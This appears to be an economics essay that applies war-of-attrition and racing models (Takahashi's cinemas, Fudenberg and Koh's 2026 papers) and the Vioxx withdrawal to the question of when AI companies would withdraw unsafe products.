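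Nobody can observe when a cinema would have closed if it had had no rivals to consider, so Takahashi estimated it. The number of cinemas in each county before the decline roughly indicates how much competition reduced profits. Closures in counties with only one cinema indicate how quickly television reduced profits, since those owners had no rival to wait for. Takahashi put both into a version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model for more than two firms and looked for the values that best reproduced the actual pattern of closures.

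The next step was to calculate when cinemas would have closed in two imaginary situations. In one, owners know each other's costs, and each closes once the cinema earns less than the owner could get by leaving. In the other, one manager chooses every closing date in the county to maximise the cinemas' combined profit. The gap between the two dates is the delay due to business stealing. Any further delay in the actual closings comes from owners not knowing each other's costs.

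| Reason for delay | Average delay, all counties with a delay | Average delay, counties with two cinemas | Profit lost, median county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals get the benefit of a closure | 2.577 years | 2.220 years | 4.68% |
| Owners don't know each other's costs | 0.099 years | 0.154 years | 0.22% |

Business stealing and private information together delayed cinemas' exit by an average of 2.7 years and cost 4.9% of profits in the median county. Business stealing accounts for 96.3% of the delay, and private information for the other 3.7%, or about five weeks.

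The estimate therefore gives only limited support to the war-of-attrition explanation. For most of the 2.7 years, the cinemas covered their costs, including what their owners could have earned elsewhere. They lost money in the hope of outlasting a rival only during about the last five weeks. The study is good evidence that firms stay longer than would suit their industry as a whole, but it gives little reason to think that firms facing a steady decline will bear years of losses. The cinemas' position was closer to the unpaid-harm situation in the first section, because the harm from staying open fell on nearby rivals.

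These figures depend heavily on the model. The model predicts the exact number of closures in 59% of counties with two or three cinemas, but in only 23% of those with more than five. The averages also leave out counties where rivalry caused no delay in the period, so the average for all counties would be lower. Takahashi kept the overall estimate of 2.7 years in the version published in 2015.

The five-week delay might have been much longer if demand had stayed the same. When Takahashi simulated the model without any further spread of television, the average delay from private information rose from about five weeks (0.099 years) to about 13 months (1.059 years). In counties with two cinemas, it rose from about eight weeks to 22 months. A falling market makes waiting more expensive and leaves less to win, so an owner with high costs gives up sooner than in a steady market. Some of the delays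 in the steady market were very long and raised the average, but half lasted less than four months.

The actual counties show a weaker version of the same pattern. In the median county with two cinemas, private information cost them 0.83% of their profits where television spread slowly and 0.57% where it spread fast. The speed of the decline made no clear difference to the cost of business stealing. Demand for AI is growing, so two AI companies that both lose money on an unsafe product could each wait much longer for the other to withdraw than two cinemas did, unless their losses are also growing.

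Having more rivals seems to have made owners quicker to close. About 9.5% of cinemas closed in counties with only one cinema, compared with 13.7% in counties with two and 15.1% in counties with three. Takahashi's explanation is that an owner with many rivals is unlikely to be among the last survivors, so may as well close early. The pattern remained after allowing for the growth of television, changes in population and the arrival of new cinemas.

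Closures also tended to come close together. In about 74% of the counties with at least two closures, the second followed the first within two years. In Takahashi's model, closures cluster because rivalry delays the first one more than the next, and because the same fall in demand hits every cinema. The first closure doesn't prompt the second, since it makes the remaining cinemas more profitable and gives them a reason to stay. When two AI companies withdraw similar products within a short time, this could also be because they faced the same lawsuits or bad publicity.

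### Which chemical plants closed

The cinema study can't show whether large or small firms leave first. The yearbook often left out the number of seats, so Takahashi treated all the cinemas in a county as alike except for their hidden costs. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, studied size directly, using data on 30 chemical products.

Small plants closed more often than large ones, and most of the firms that left were small. Most people would expect this if large plants are cheaper to run, but it is the opposite of Ghemawat and Nalebuff's basic result. Among plants of equal size, however, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. Lieberman concludes that both predictions have some support.

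The two findings are compatible. Costs matter a great deal, and small plants often have higher costs, but a firm that closes one of several plants benefits from the higher price at the plants it keeps. Coate and Kleit describe a model by the economist Michael Whinston in which one firm owns two plants and its rival owns one. If all three plants are the same size, the first firm gets half of the benefit from the higher price when it closes one plant, whereas the rival gets none when it closes its only plant. The firm with two plants therefore has more reason to close one first.

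Other industries don't show a simple pattern in who leaves first either. In their survey of earlier research, Erlei and Springmann report that the British steel-castings firms most likely to close plants were diversified and financially strong. In the American cotton-textile industry, profitability didn't explain which firms left. The steel result is a reason not to assume that the richest company will always hold out longest. A rich company can afford to wait, but it also has other businesses to invest in.

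An AI company with several products is like the firm with several plants. If it withdraws one chatbot, some users may move to another of its products, and it keeps their subscriptions. A company with only one product loses all its subscriptions. Companies with many products are therefore likely to withdraw individual ones more readily, while single-product companies are likely to look for ways to remove only one function or stop serving only one group of users.

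### Exit barriers

Firms often face a penalty for leaving a market, though the models so far assume they don't. *Overcoming Exit Barriers* (Harrigan, 2013) describes what keeps companies in businesses with low or negative returns. Some barriers are financial, such as specialised machinery that can be sold only for scrap, or pensions and clean-up costs that fall due when a plant closes. In New Jersey, makers of obsolete electronic components calculated that keeping their plants running until the workers retired was better than paying the medical costs of laying them off.

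Other barriers come from a company's relations with its customers. It may have signed long contracts, or fear that dropping one service will damage the reputation of its other services. Insurers, for example, may not be allowed to abandon existing customers, and the telephone company AT&T had to support older equipment long after it wanted to stop.

Managers' feelings can also delay an exit. One appliance company had to wait for its chief executive to retire before it could drop a waffle-maker that people had stopped buying. Harrigan also mentions boards that put off selling the business their company was named after. The same reluctance might affect Character.AI, whose name describes the chatbots it would have to give up.

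Harrigan found that in declining industries, barriers to exit were highest for firms with large market shares, strong brands and a reputation for quality. In industries with little or no growth, the strongest barrier was the expectation of future growth. Both findings suggest that leading AI companies, which have well-known products and expect their market to grow, would be slow to withdraw unsafe systems.

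A competitor can sometimes help a firm overcome these barriers. Harrigan (1980), in *The Effect of Exit Barriers Upon Strategic Flexibility*, suggests that a company could buy a weaker rival's assets so that the rival can afford to leave, though only a buyer that considers the business very important is likely to do so. In her later article, she adds that the buyer may destroy the plant to keep new competitors from acquiring it. An AI company that bought a rival's computing equipment would probably want to use it, so the purchase might not help the public any more than the buyout in the first section.

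### Does excess capacity keep AI products in service?

Demand for cinema seats was falling, while demand for AI products is growing. But the profit left after lawsuits, fines and settlements may still shrink in AI, and the model can then give the same result. Suppose growing demand raises the price by 1 each year, but the liability on each unit of capacity rises by 2. Profit per unit then falls by 1 a year, as it did in the example, and the large firm again leaves in year 7.

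If every provider pays the same amount per user, rising liability should therefore drive out the largest provider first. I don't put much weight on this prediction.

Small chemical plants closed more often than large ones, even though the small plants had a similar advantage in theory. A large AI company can also spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over many more users than a small one can.

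The more important difference is whether the capacity has another use afterwards. Coate and Kleit compare a gas pipeline from an offshore platform with the helicopter that serves it. If the gas business declines, the pipeline has no other use, but the helicopter can work for somebody else. Much of an AI company's computing power is like the helicopter, because the chips that run one model can usually run another. The money spent training the withdrawn model is more like the pipeline.

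The next table applies this to the earlier example, with the same terms for both firms. A firm leaves when its profit per unit from staying falls below what the unit would earn, or cost, after withdrawal.

| After withdrawal, each unit of capacity | Yearly profit per unit after withdrawal | Large firm leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Stands idle under a contract that still costs the firm 3 | −3 | year 10 |
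| Closes, which saves the full upkeep of 4 | 0 | year 7 |
| Runs another product | 3 | year 4 |

When computing power is scarce, a company is likely to be in the last row. It may have other products waiting for the chips, so keeping an unsafe product online means giving up those uses, even if the product makes money. Long supply contracts don't change this if the company can use the computing power elsewhere or resell it. They matter in a slump, when nobody else wants the capacity and the company has to pay for it anyway. The same contract could therefore delay a withdrawal by several years in a slump but have no effect when computing power is scarce.

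Scarcity also affects how much a firm gains when its rival leaves. In the example, the remaining firm gains from a higher price. An AI company would also hope to gain the departing firm's users, but it can serve them only if it has spare computing power. If it doesn't, and it can't raise its prices much, it has less reason to wait for its rival to leave. The departing company also has less reason to fear that its users will switch to a competitor and stay there.

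AI companies have another advantage over a steelmaker or a cinema owner. Harrigan notes that firms that lease their products can move customers to the latest generation, and so avoid some of the damage that withdrawal does to customer relations. Most AI companies sell access over the internet, which works much like leasing. They can switch a customer from an unsafe model to a safer one without collecting any equipment or closing a building, although a business that has built software around the old model may still object.

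Excess capacity is therefore probably a weak reason to keep an unsafe AI product in service while computing power is scarce. Expected growth is likely to be a much stronger reason. A cinema owner who closed in 1953 gave up a few more years in a declining trade, but an AI company that withdraws its main product may fear losing its place in a growing market.

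## A 2026 model of firms that would stop if their rival stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh revised on 17 August 2026, models two firms in roughly the position that Hassabis and Amodei described at Davos. Firms that stop developing the technology keep selling what they have already built, so only parts of the model apply to withdrawing a product.

Both firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm is advancing. The risk depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, as if disaster would strike when the leader crossed some unknown line.

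A firm that stops alone therefore falls behind without removing the danger. If the danger is small compared with the profit from advancing, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what the other does. If the danger is larger, the firms face a coordination problem.

### Why firms stop in time when they can see each other

A small advance permanently raises a firm's profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing them all. If the two firms are level and one believes its rival will stay where it is, that firm would still advance as long as the proportional gain per period exceeds the chance of disaster per period. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past the first point where the gain no longer exceeds the risk, so this point is a ceiling on the technology. In the 31 July version, they describe it as the point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival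 was about to stop.

In one example, the firms compete for market share. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 per period by improving its product, and another 0.5 by taking customers from its rival. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 per period, grows by about half each period, and reaches the ceiling of 0.8 after 3.5 periods. If market shares were fixed, the firms would stop after one period, when the rate of disaster reached 0.3. Competition for customers can therefore lead both firms to accept a much greater danger, even though they can see each other perfectly.

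The proof works backwards from the last firm still advancing. Suppose firm A has already stopped and firm B has reached the ceiling. B knows that A will never move again, and the extra profit from advancing further doesn't justify the risk, so B stops too.

Now suppose both firms reach the ceiling together. If A stops, B will see it and, for the reason just given, stop too, which ends the danger at once. If A continues, the best case is that B stands still, and even then continuing isn't worth the risk. If B advances as well, A does even worse. So A stops, and the same reasoning applies to B. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will follow.

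In some equilibria, one firm stops well before the ceiling and the other goes a little further. But at least one firm always goes as far as a firm with no active competitor would, which is 1.9 periods in the example.

This result needs each firm to be sure its rival will notice when it stops and will then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh go on to drop these assumptions one at a time.

### When news of a stop arrives late

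Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, called the detection lag. Let ω be the detection rate, the chance per period that the news arrives if it hasn't already. The mean lag is then 1/ω periods. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh use an example to see whether stopping first is worthwhile. A firm's profit grows at a constant rate α while it advances and shrinks at a constant rate β while its rival advances. Disaster occurs at rate λ, and the firm discounts future profits at rate r. Fudenberg and Koh assume that λ is larger than α, so both firms would want to stop immediately if they could be sure of stopping together.

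The race value is what a firm's future profits are worth if both firms race forever, for each unit of profit it makes now. Profits grow at α − β, but the firm discounts them at r and may lose them all at rate λ. A stream of money that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate x is worth 1/x in total, so

race value = 1/(r + λ − α + β).

The stop value is what those profits are worth if the firm stops now and its rival races on until it hears the news, then stops too. While it waits, the firm's profit starts at 1 and shrinks at β, and r and λ reduce its value as before. The wait ends at rate ω, after which the firm has a safe and constant income worth 1/r for each unit of profit. This gives

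stop value = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β).

The two values are equal at the detection rate

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the threshold ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which corresponds to a mean lag of 15 periods. Racing is worth 1.18. Stopping is worth 0.74 if the rival never hears the news and 10 if it hears immediately.

If the mean lag is longer than 15 periods, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Both firms stopping at the start is also an equilibrium, if each expects the other to stop. With a shorter lag, neither firm would race forever against a rival that would race until it heard the news, and every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

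The threshold lag of 15 periods is long, given that disaster strikes after one period of racing on average. With that lag, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race. This example suggests that slow news alone is unlikely to keep two firms racing if each is sure the other would respond to it.

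Greater danger also makes firms more willing to stop first. If λ doubles to 2, they will do so even with a mean lag of 35 periods. Fast-growing profits make them less willing, because a firm earns that growth only by racing.

### A short war of attrition

Even when a firm is better off stopping first than racing forever, it does better still by stopping second, because it keeps advancing until it hears that its rival has stopped and so ends up slightly ahead. Each firm therefore has some reason to wait for the other, as in an ordinary war of attrition.

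In this model, the winner gains very little, because it stops as soon as it hears that its rival has stopped, instead of taking over the market. If that news takes a tenth of a period to arrive on average, stopping second instead of first is worth about 0.63 in the example, while each firm loses about 7.5 for every period that both delay. A firm that waited a twelfth of a period would therefore lose as much as it could hope to gain. The advantage of stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the time the news takes to arrive, so firms also wait less when news travels faster.

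Fudenberg and Koh derive a general upper limit on how long, on average, the firms continue past the ceiling if no disaster interrupts them. If one period in the example is a year, the limit is about 15 days when news takes a day on average to arrive, and five months when it takes a week. When news takes longer than about 20 days, they can show that the firms eventually stop, but not how soon. The actual delays could be much shorter than these limits.

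### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, which they call a crazy type. Such a rival need not be irrational. Amodei's worry that foreign adversaries would keep building whatever American companies did has the same effect on the decision.

Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is willing to stop, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is willing. Odds of 0.09 therefore mean a probability of about 8%. In the example, stopping when the rival never stops lowers a firm's value from 1.18 to 0.74, so trust has to be high enough to justify risking a loss of 0.44.

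The firms can stop in two ways. They might both stop on a date that each expects, without waiting for news. The temptation then is to carry on a little and check that the other has really stopped. Checking protects the firm from being the only one to stop, but if the rival has stopped, the firm has prolonged the danger for nothing. Stopping together is an equilibrium if

odds × cost of checking on a rival that has stopped ≥ 0.44.

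Alternatively, one firm might stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears. This is worthwhile if

odds × (stop value − race value) ≥ 0.44.

Faster news makes it easier for firms to check on each other, which undermines stopping together. But it also lets the rival respond sooner, which encourages a firm to stop first.

When detection is fairly slow, the model gives three levels of trust. With low trust, neither condition holds, every equilibrium is a race and disaster is certain. With medium trust, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms may still each keep waiting for the other, but the upper limit on this risk is inversely proportional to the square of the odds each firm gives that the other is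 willing to stop. With a mean lag of one period, the chance that both race forever is at most about 6% if each firm gives the other a one in three chance of being willing to stop, and 1.5% if each gives the other an even chance.

When detection is fast enough, the middle level vanishes. The table shows what happens as detection speeds up and the odds stay at 0.09.

| Detection rate | Mean lag in periods | What the firms do |
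|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | More than 2.3 | They may stop together or race forever |
| 0.43 to 1.79 | 2.3 to 0.56 | They race forever |
| Above 1.79 | Less than 0.56 | A firm may stop first, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Better monitoring can therefore make disaster certain before it makes stopping possible again. Even then, the firms don't go back to stopping together, because checking is now even easier, so one of them has to stop first. Some risk also remains. At these odds, even with instant detection, Fudenberg and Koh can show only that two willing firms have at most a 30% chance of racing forever.

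In this example, better monitoring does less damage than it appears to. It does damage only when each firm believes there is a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If both firms correctly put that chance at 9%, the chance that both are willing is less than 1%, and otherwise at least one firm races until disaster strikes anyway. Losing the chance to stop together matters much more if the firms' suspicion of each other is mistaken and both would have stopped.

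With other numbers, the problem also arises at higher levels of trust. If r is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, and the other values stay the same, faster detection does the same damage when each firm thinks there is a 65% to 78% chance that its rival is willing. Both firms are then willing in about half of all cases. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate any of these quantities for real companies, so nobody can say whether AI companies are in the harmful range.

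A company that wants its rivals to stop probably gains more by convincing them that it would stop too than by giving them slightly faster news of what it is doing. If every firm is sure that the others would stop, even a very long lag in seeing what they do causes little harm. But in the original example, if each firm thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop, they race to disaster even if they can see each other's actions perfectly.

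### Pauses that firms can reverse

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published on 24 September, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether companies interested only in profit could do this without government intervention. In their model, a firm can pause, resume or change speed at any time, up to a maximum speed of 1.

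The risk of disaster also works differently. It depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms can go. If both firms pause while they are ahead of it, the risk continues until safety research catches up. There is no risk if they advance exactly in step with it, which the paper calls pacing.

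When the firms are level with safety research, the choice is between growing at full speed with some risk and growing at speed g without any. In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. For each unit of current profit, racing together is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) and pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is better for both firms if

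λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

In that case, permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing. Above a second threshold, (1 − g)α, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the risk grows with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with a kind of average they call the effective hazard.

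With α = 2, β = 1 and a disaster rate of 0.9, the outcome depends on the speed of safety research as follows.

| Speed of safety research (firms' maximum is 1) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Equilibria at a disaster rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

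Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. But pacing works only if the firms aren't already too far ahead of safety research. If they are, a pause would mean a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so even firms that would otherwise pace each other prefer to keep racing.

A firm that slows down on its own can reduce the danger only if it is in the lead. If it is level with a rival that continues at full speed, the rival becomes the leader and the danger grows as before. The leader therefore has to be willing to let its rival catch up. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down, the follower advances at full speed until it draws level, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does.

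Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader is level with safety research and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader slows down and the follower catches up and keeps racing, the leader's value is 0.340 for each unit of current profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. If the follower slows down too, their formulas give the leader about 0.370, or 7% more than racing. Slowing down would therefore be worthwhile for the leader if it thought the follower was at least 17% likely to do the same.

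### Hidden progress inside companies

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops would like its rival to know it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the opposite problem, in which a firm appears to hold back but is secretly racing. AI companies have more capable models internally than the ones they release. In the paper's model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys the technology, after a fixed lag, which is also when the profits and the danger begin.

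If both firms have agreed to keep pace with safety research, one of them can race in secret until it releases its first new model. By the time its rival sees the model and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't make up. The longer this takes, the larger the lead, and the less the threat of retaliation deters cheating.

In the middle row of the last table, where r = 3 and the rate of disaster is constant, the longest lag at which pacing can last depends on that rate.

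| Rate of disaster per period | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing can't last at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | 0.27 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy thus matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is great enough, a firm has its own reasons to match its rival, and if it is small, even seeing everything its rival does wouldn't help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

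The equivalent for a product already in service would be a company that announces a withdrawal but quietly keeps the system running for some business customers, or for itself. The public would see the chatbot go offline, but a rival would have no easy way to learn about the private contracts. The lag could then be long even though the withdrawal was visible immediately.

### What a withdrawing firm gives up

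Because firms in both papers keep the income from their existing products, stopping looks much cheaper than withdrawal.

A small change to the example from *Racing to Ruin* shows how large the saving is. In this version, a firm that stops keeps only part of its profit, perhaps from other products or from a safer version of the same one. Everything else stays the same, with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The middle column of the table assumes the rival is certain to follow once it hears the news, and the last column assumes it hears immediately.

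| Share of profit kept after stopping | Longest mean lag at which stopping first beats racing forever | Lowest chance of a willing rival at which stopping first beats racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 periods | 5% |
| 50% | 3.5 periods | 17% |
| 25% | 1 period | 43% |
| 10% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Firms that lose most of their profit by withdrawing therefore need much more trust in each other. Below about 17% (one-sixth), a firm wouldn't withdraw even if it saw its rival do so. The backward-induction argument then fails at its first step, because the last firm doesn't want to stop.

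If a firm earns everything from one unsafe product, fear of a disaster gives it no reason to withdraw that product, because after withdrawing it the firm would have no profits left for the disaster to destroy. It might still withdraw because of lawsuits or fines, as in the earlier examples. A company with several products has much more to lose from a disaster that discredits the whole industry, so it has more reason to withdraw an unsafe one if it expects its rivals to do the same.

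The firms in both papers also care about disaster only because it would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted society's losses too. If a company pays for little of the harm its chatbot does, λ is small from its point of view. This is the unpaid-harm situation, in which neither trust nor better monitoring would help.

### Harm that adds up, and danger that remains

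*Racing to Ruin* assumes that two firms at the same level are no more dangerous than one. Harm from products in use usually adds up across firms, so two unsafe chatbots with a million users each will probably hurt about twice as many people as one. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the risk grow with the number of firms still advancing.

A ceiling still exists in this case, but it depends on the danger one firm creates alone, because the last firm to stop faces only its own risk and the others know it will decide on that basis. If each firm in the market-share example contributes half of the original danger, the ceiling rises from 3.5 periods to 5.2, even though two firms racing together are as dangerous as before. The firms may stop before then, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

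When risk is additive, a firm also has a reason to stop alone, because stopping reduces the danger it faces. But if all of its customers would move to an equally unsafe rival, the original assumption that stopping alone achieves nothing is closer to the truth.

The second change in the appendix is that the danger stays at the level it had reached when both firms stopped, so stopping only prevents it from growing. A firm compares the proportional gain from advancing with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the speed at which the danger is growing. In the market-share example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from advancing when the firms are level is 0.8. The ceiling therefore disappears, and the proof no longer rules out the firms racing forever. If the danger didn't grow at all, advancing would add no risk and the firms would have no reason to stop.

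This case describes fairly well companies that stop training new models but leave dangerous ones in service. If the remaining danger comes from use, withdrawing those models would end it. The original assumption that the danger ends when both firms stop therefore fits withdrawal better, in this respect, than it fits a pause in development. Both results in the appendix assume that firms see each other stop immediately and have no doubts about each other, so they don't show how additive or lasting danger would interact with mistrust or with delays in learning that a rival has stopped.

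Stopping is also permanent in *Racing to Ruin*, whereas a company that suspends a chatbot can wait a week and restore it if its rival hasn't followed. The company would lose a week's revenue and some customers, which may be much less than it would lose by stopping for good while its rival continued. It therefore needs less trust to go first. But the rival's suspension is also less reassuring, because the rival can restore its own product just as easily. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that abandons restraint can expect the other to start racing again, and that threat can keep both restrained. Two companies that had suspended their chatbots would need a similar understanding, and each would have to keep checking that the other's product was still offline.

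## The Vioxx withdrawal of 2004: what leaving first does to a firm's reputation

In most of the models so far, a firm that withdraws its product loses the income from it, but its reputation doesn't change. In reality, customers, investors and courts may draw conclusions from the decision about both the firm and its rivals. The painkiller Vioxx is a useful case because one large company withdrew it while another kept two similar drugs on sale.

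### Merck leaves and Pfizer stays

Merck's Vioxx was a COX-2 inhibitor, a class of painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Pfizer sold two others, Celebrex and Bextra. Vioxx earned Merck $2.5 billion in 2003 and was its second-biggest brand, according to Pharmafile's *Markets stunned as Merck withdraws blockbuster Vioxx* (2004).

The first serious warning came in March 2000 from a trial called VIGOR. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that patients taking Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck pointed to other trials in which Vioxx had done no worse than a placebo. In August 2004, a study sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that patients on the highest dose of Vioxx had three times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death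 compared with patients on Celebrex. Merck said it "strongly disagrees", according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*.

A month later, Merck had results from its own trial, APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. About 2,600 patients took either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Patients on Vioxx had 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events, compared with 26 among those on the placebo. *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention* reports a relative risk of 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment.

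Merck stopped the trial and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) confirms that the regulator had not required the withdrawal. Merck withdrew while Pfizer was still selling, so it was evidently not waiting for Pfizer to go first. Vioxx was making a great deal of money, so the delay since 2000 looks more like a company disputing the evidence against its product than like a war of attrition.

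In its letter to doctors, Merck said it could probably have kept Vioxx on sale with a new label, but withdrew it partly because patients could take competitors' drugs instead. Rivals can therefore make a withdrawal easier to justify, as long as their products are safer. But Merck described the relevance of its trial to other drugs in the class as "unknown".

Merck's result prompted safety reviews of similar trials of Celebrex. In one of them, there were 18 non-fatal heart attacks and 11 deaths from heart disease among 1,356 patients on Celebrex, compared with 3 heart attacks and 1 death among 679 on a placebo, according to *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. The patients on Celebrex were taking two or four times the usual dose for arthritis. Researchers stopped giving them the drug in December 2004, and Pfizer stopped advertising Celebrex to the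 public.

In April 2005, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra because of heart risks and severe skin reactions, and Pfizer did so. Celebrex stayed on sale with a prominent warning. Its sales fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005, while Pfizer lost nearly all of the $1.3 billion that Bextra had brought in. Pfizer therefore benefited little at first from staying in the market longer than Merck. Sales of Celebrex, by then the only COX-2 inhibitor on the US market, recovered to about $2.5 billion by 2008.

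It took much longer to settle whether patients were safer on Celebrex. In 2016, PRECISION, a trial of 24,000 patients, found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen, although more than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug early.

### How much of Merck's loss came from leaving

Merck's shares fell 27% to $33 on the day of the announcement, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. PBS (2004) put the loss in market value at about $26 billion in early trading, more than ten times the drug's annual sales.

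Some of this was lost profit. Assuming Vioxx would have sold at the same rate for another nine years, and half of the revenue would have been profit, Merck gave up about $11 billion. Another part was legal settlements. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of about 27,000 lawsuits, $950 million in 2011 to federal and state governments over its marketing of the drug, and $830 million in 2016 to shareholders. Together, the lost profit and settlements come to about $18 billion. The remaining $8 billion covers legal fees, damage to Merck's reputation, and any settlements that investors feared but Merck never had to pay, and nobody can say how much belongs to each.

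The whole $26 billion would also be the wrong estimate for another company deciding whether to withdraw a product, because investors learned on the same morning that Vioxx was dangerous and that Merck was withdrawing it. If Merck had published the trial and kept selling the drug with a warning, its shares would still have fallen, sales would have shrunk and patients would have sued. The cost of withdrawing the drug is only the difference between that outcome and the actual one, and it could be small or even negative.

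### Admission or responsibility

People may take a withdrawal as an admission that the product was dangerous, or as a sign that the company is acting responsibly. Merck encouraged the second view by stressing that it had gone further than it had to. But, as Pharmafile noted, Merck had until then denied that the risk was significant, which made the withdrawal look like an admission.

Both readings can be correct at once. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and half are careless, and that a suspected danger is equally likely to be serious or mild. Careful companies withdraw in either case, while careless ones withdraw only if the danger is serious. Someone who sees a withdrawal should raise both the chance that the danger is serious and the chance that the company is careful from one-half to two-thirds.

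How much credit a company gets for being careful depends on when it acts. Once everyone knows that the danger is serious, even careless companies withdraw, so withdrawing is no longer evidence of good character. If Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2000, when the evidence was still open to argument, it would have had a better claim to be responsible. But when a company withdraws a product early, customers who aren't yet convinced of the danger may be angry to lose something they like, as many users of GPT-4o were.

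Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol in 1982 is the usual example of a withdrawal that improved a company's reputation. Someone had put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller in shops around Chicago, killing seven people. The company recalled the capsules across the country, brought them back in tamper-resistant packaging that dealt with the danger, and regained most of its market within about a year. It could do this without admitting any fault in its own work. An AI company withdrawing a chatbot it designed and trained is closer to Merck's position.

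### Damage to rivals and customers gained

A drug's withdrawal can help or hurt its competitors. Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, point out that patients may switch to the remaining drugs in the same class, or may come to distrust the whole class. If they distrust it, they may turn to a different class that is less likely to share the problem.

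Both effects change the prize for outlasting a rival. In the earlier example, a prize of $600 million led to a mean wait of 30 months. If the rival's withdrawal drives away customers worth $400 million, the prize is only $200 million and the mean wait falls to 10 months. If the damage exceeds the gain, a firm that is losing money has no reason to wait. A firm that is still making money may stay, but it will hope that its rival stays too.

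Evidence from other drugs is mixed. In *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals*, Cawley and Rizzo (2008) studied withdrawals in six classes of drug between 1997 and 2001 and found stronger evidence of harm to the remaining drugs than of gains. In a 2005 working paper with the same title, they had concluded that more patients gave up the remaining drugs but that overall use of those drugs rose. Because the result changed direction between versions, it is weak support for either view.

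Whether a withdrawal helps or hurts rivals probably depends most on the type of defect. When Firestone recalled tyres fitted to the Ford Explorer in 2000, the shares of major competitors in both industries rose, according to *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004). The fault was in particular tyres, and drivers could buy another brand. The danger in Vioxx might have come from how the whole class of drugs works, so suspicion also fell on Pfizer.

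The same distinction should apply to AI. If one company withdraws a chatbot because of a botched update, its competitors can expect to gain users. But if the cause is a weakness that all such models share, the withdrawal may lead regulators and journalists to test the rivals' products, as Merck's trial led to a review of Pfizer's drugs. A company that knows its own product has the same flaw therefore has less to gain from waiting for a rival to withdraw first.

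### Share prices after other recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) is the classic study of investors' reactions. It compared each company's share price with the market over about two weeks around the news of a recall. The table gives the average change relative to the market.

| Recalls | Recalling company | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 32 drug recalls, 1974–82 | −6.1% | −1.2% |
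| 116 car recalls, 1967–81 | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| The 63 car recalls from 1975–81 | −2.5% | −2.4% |

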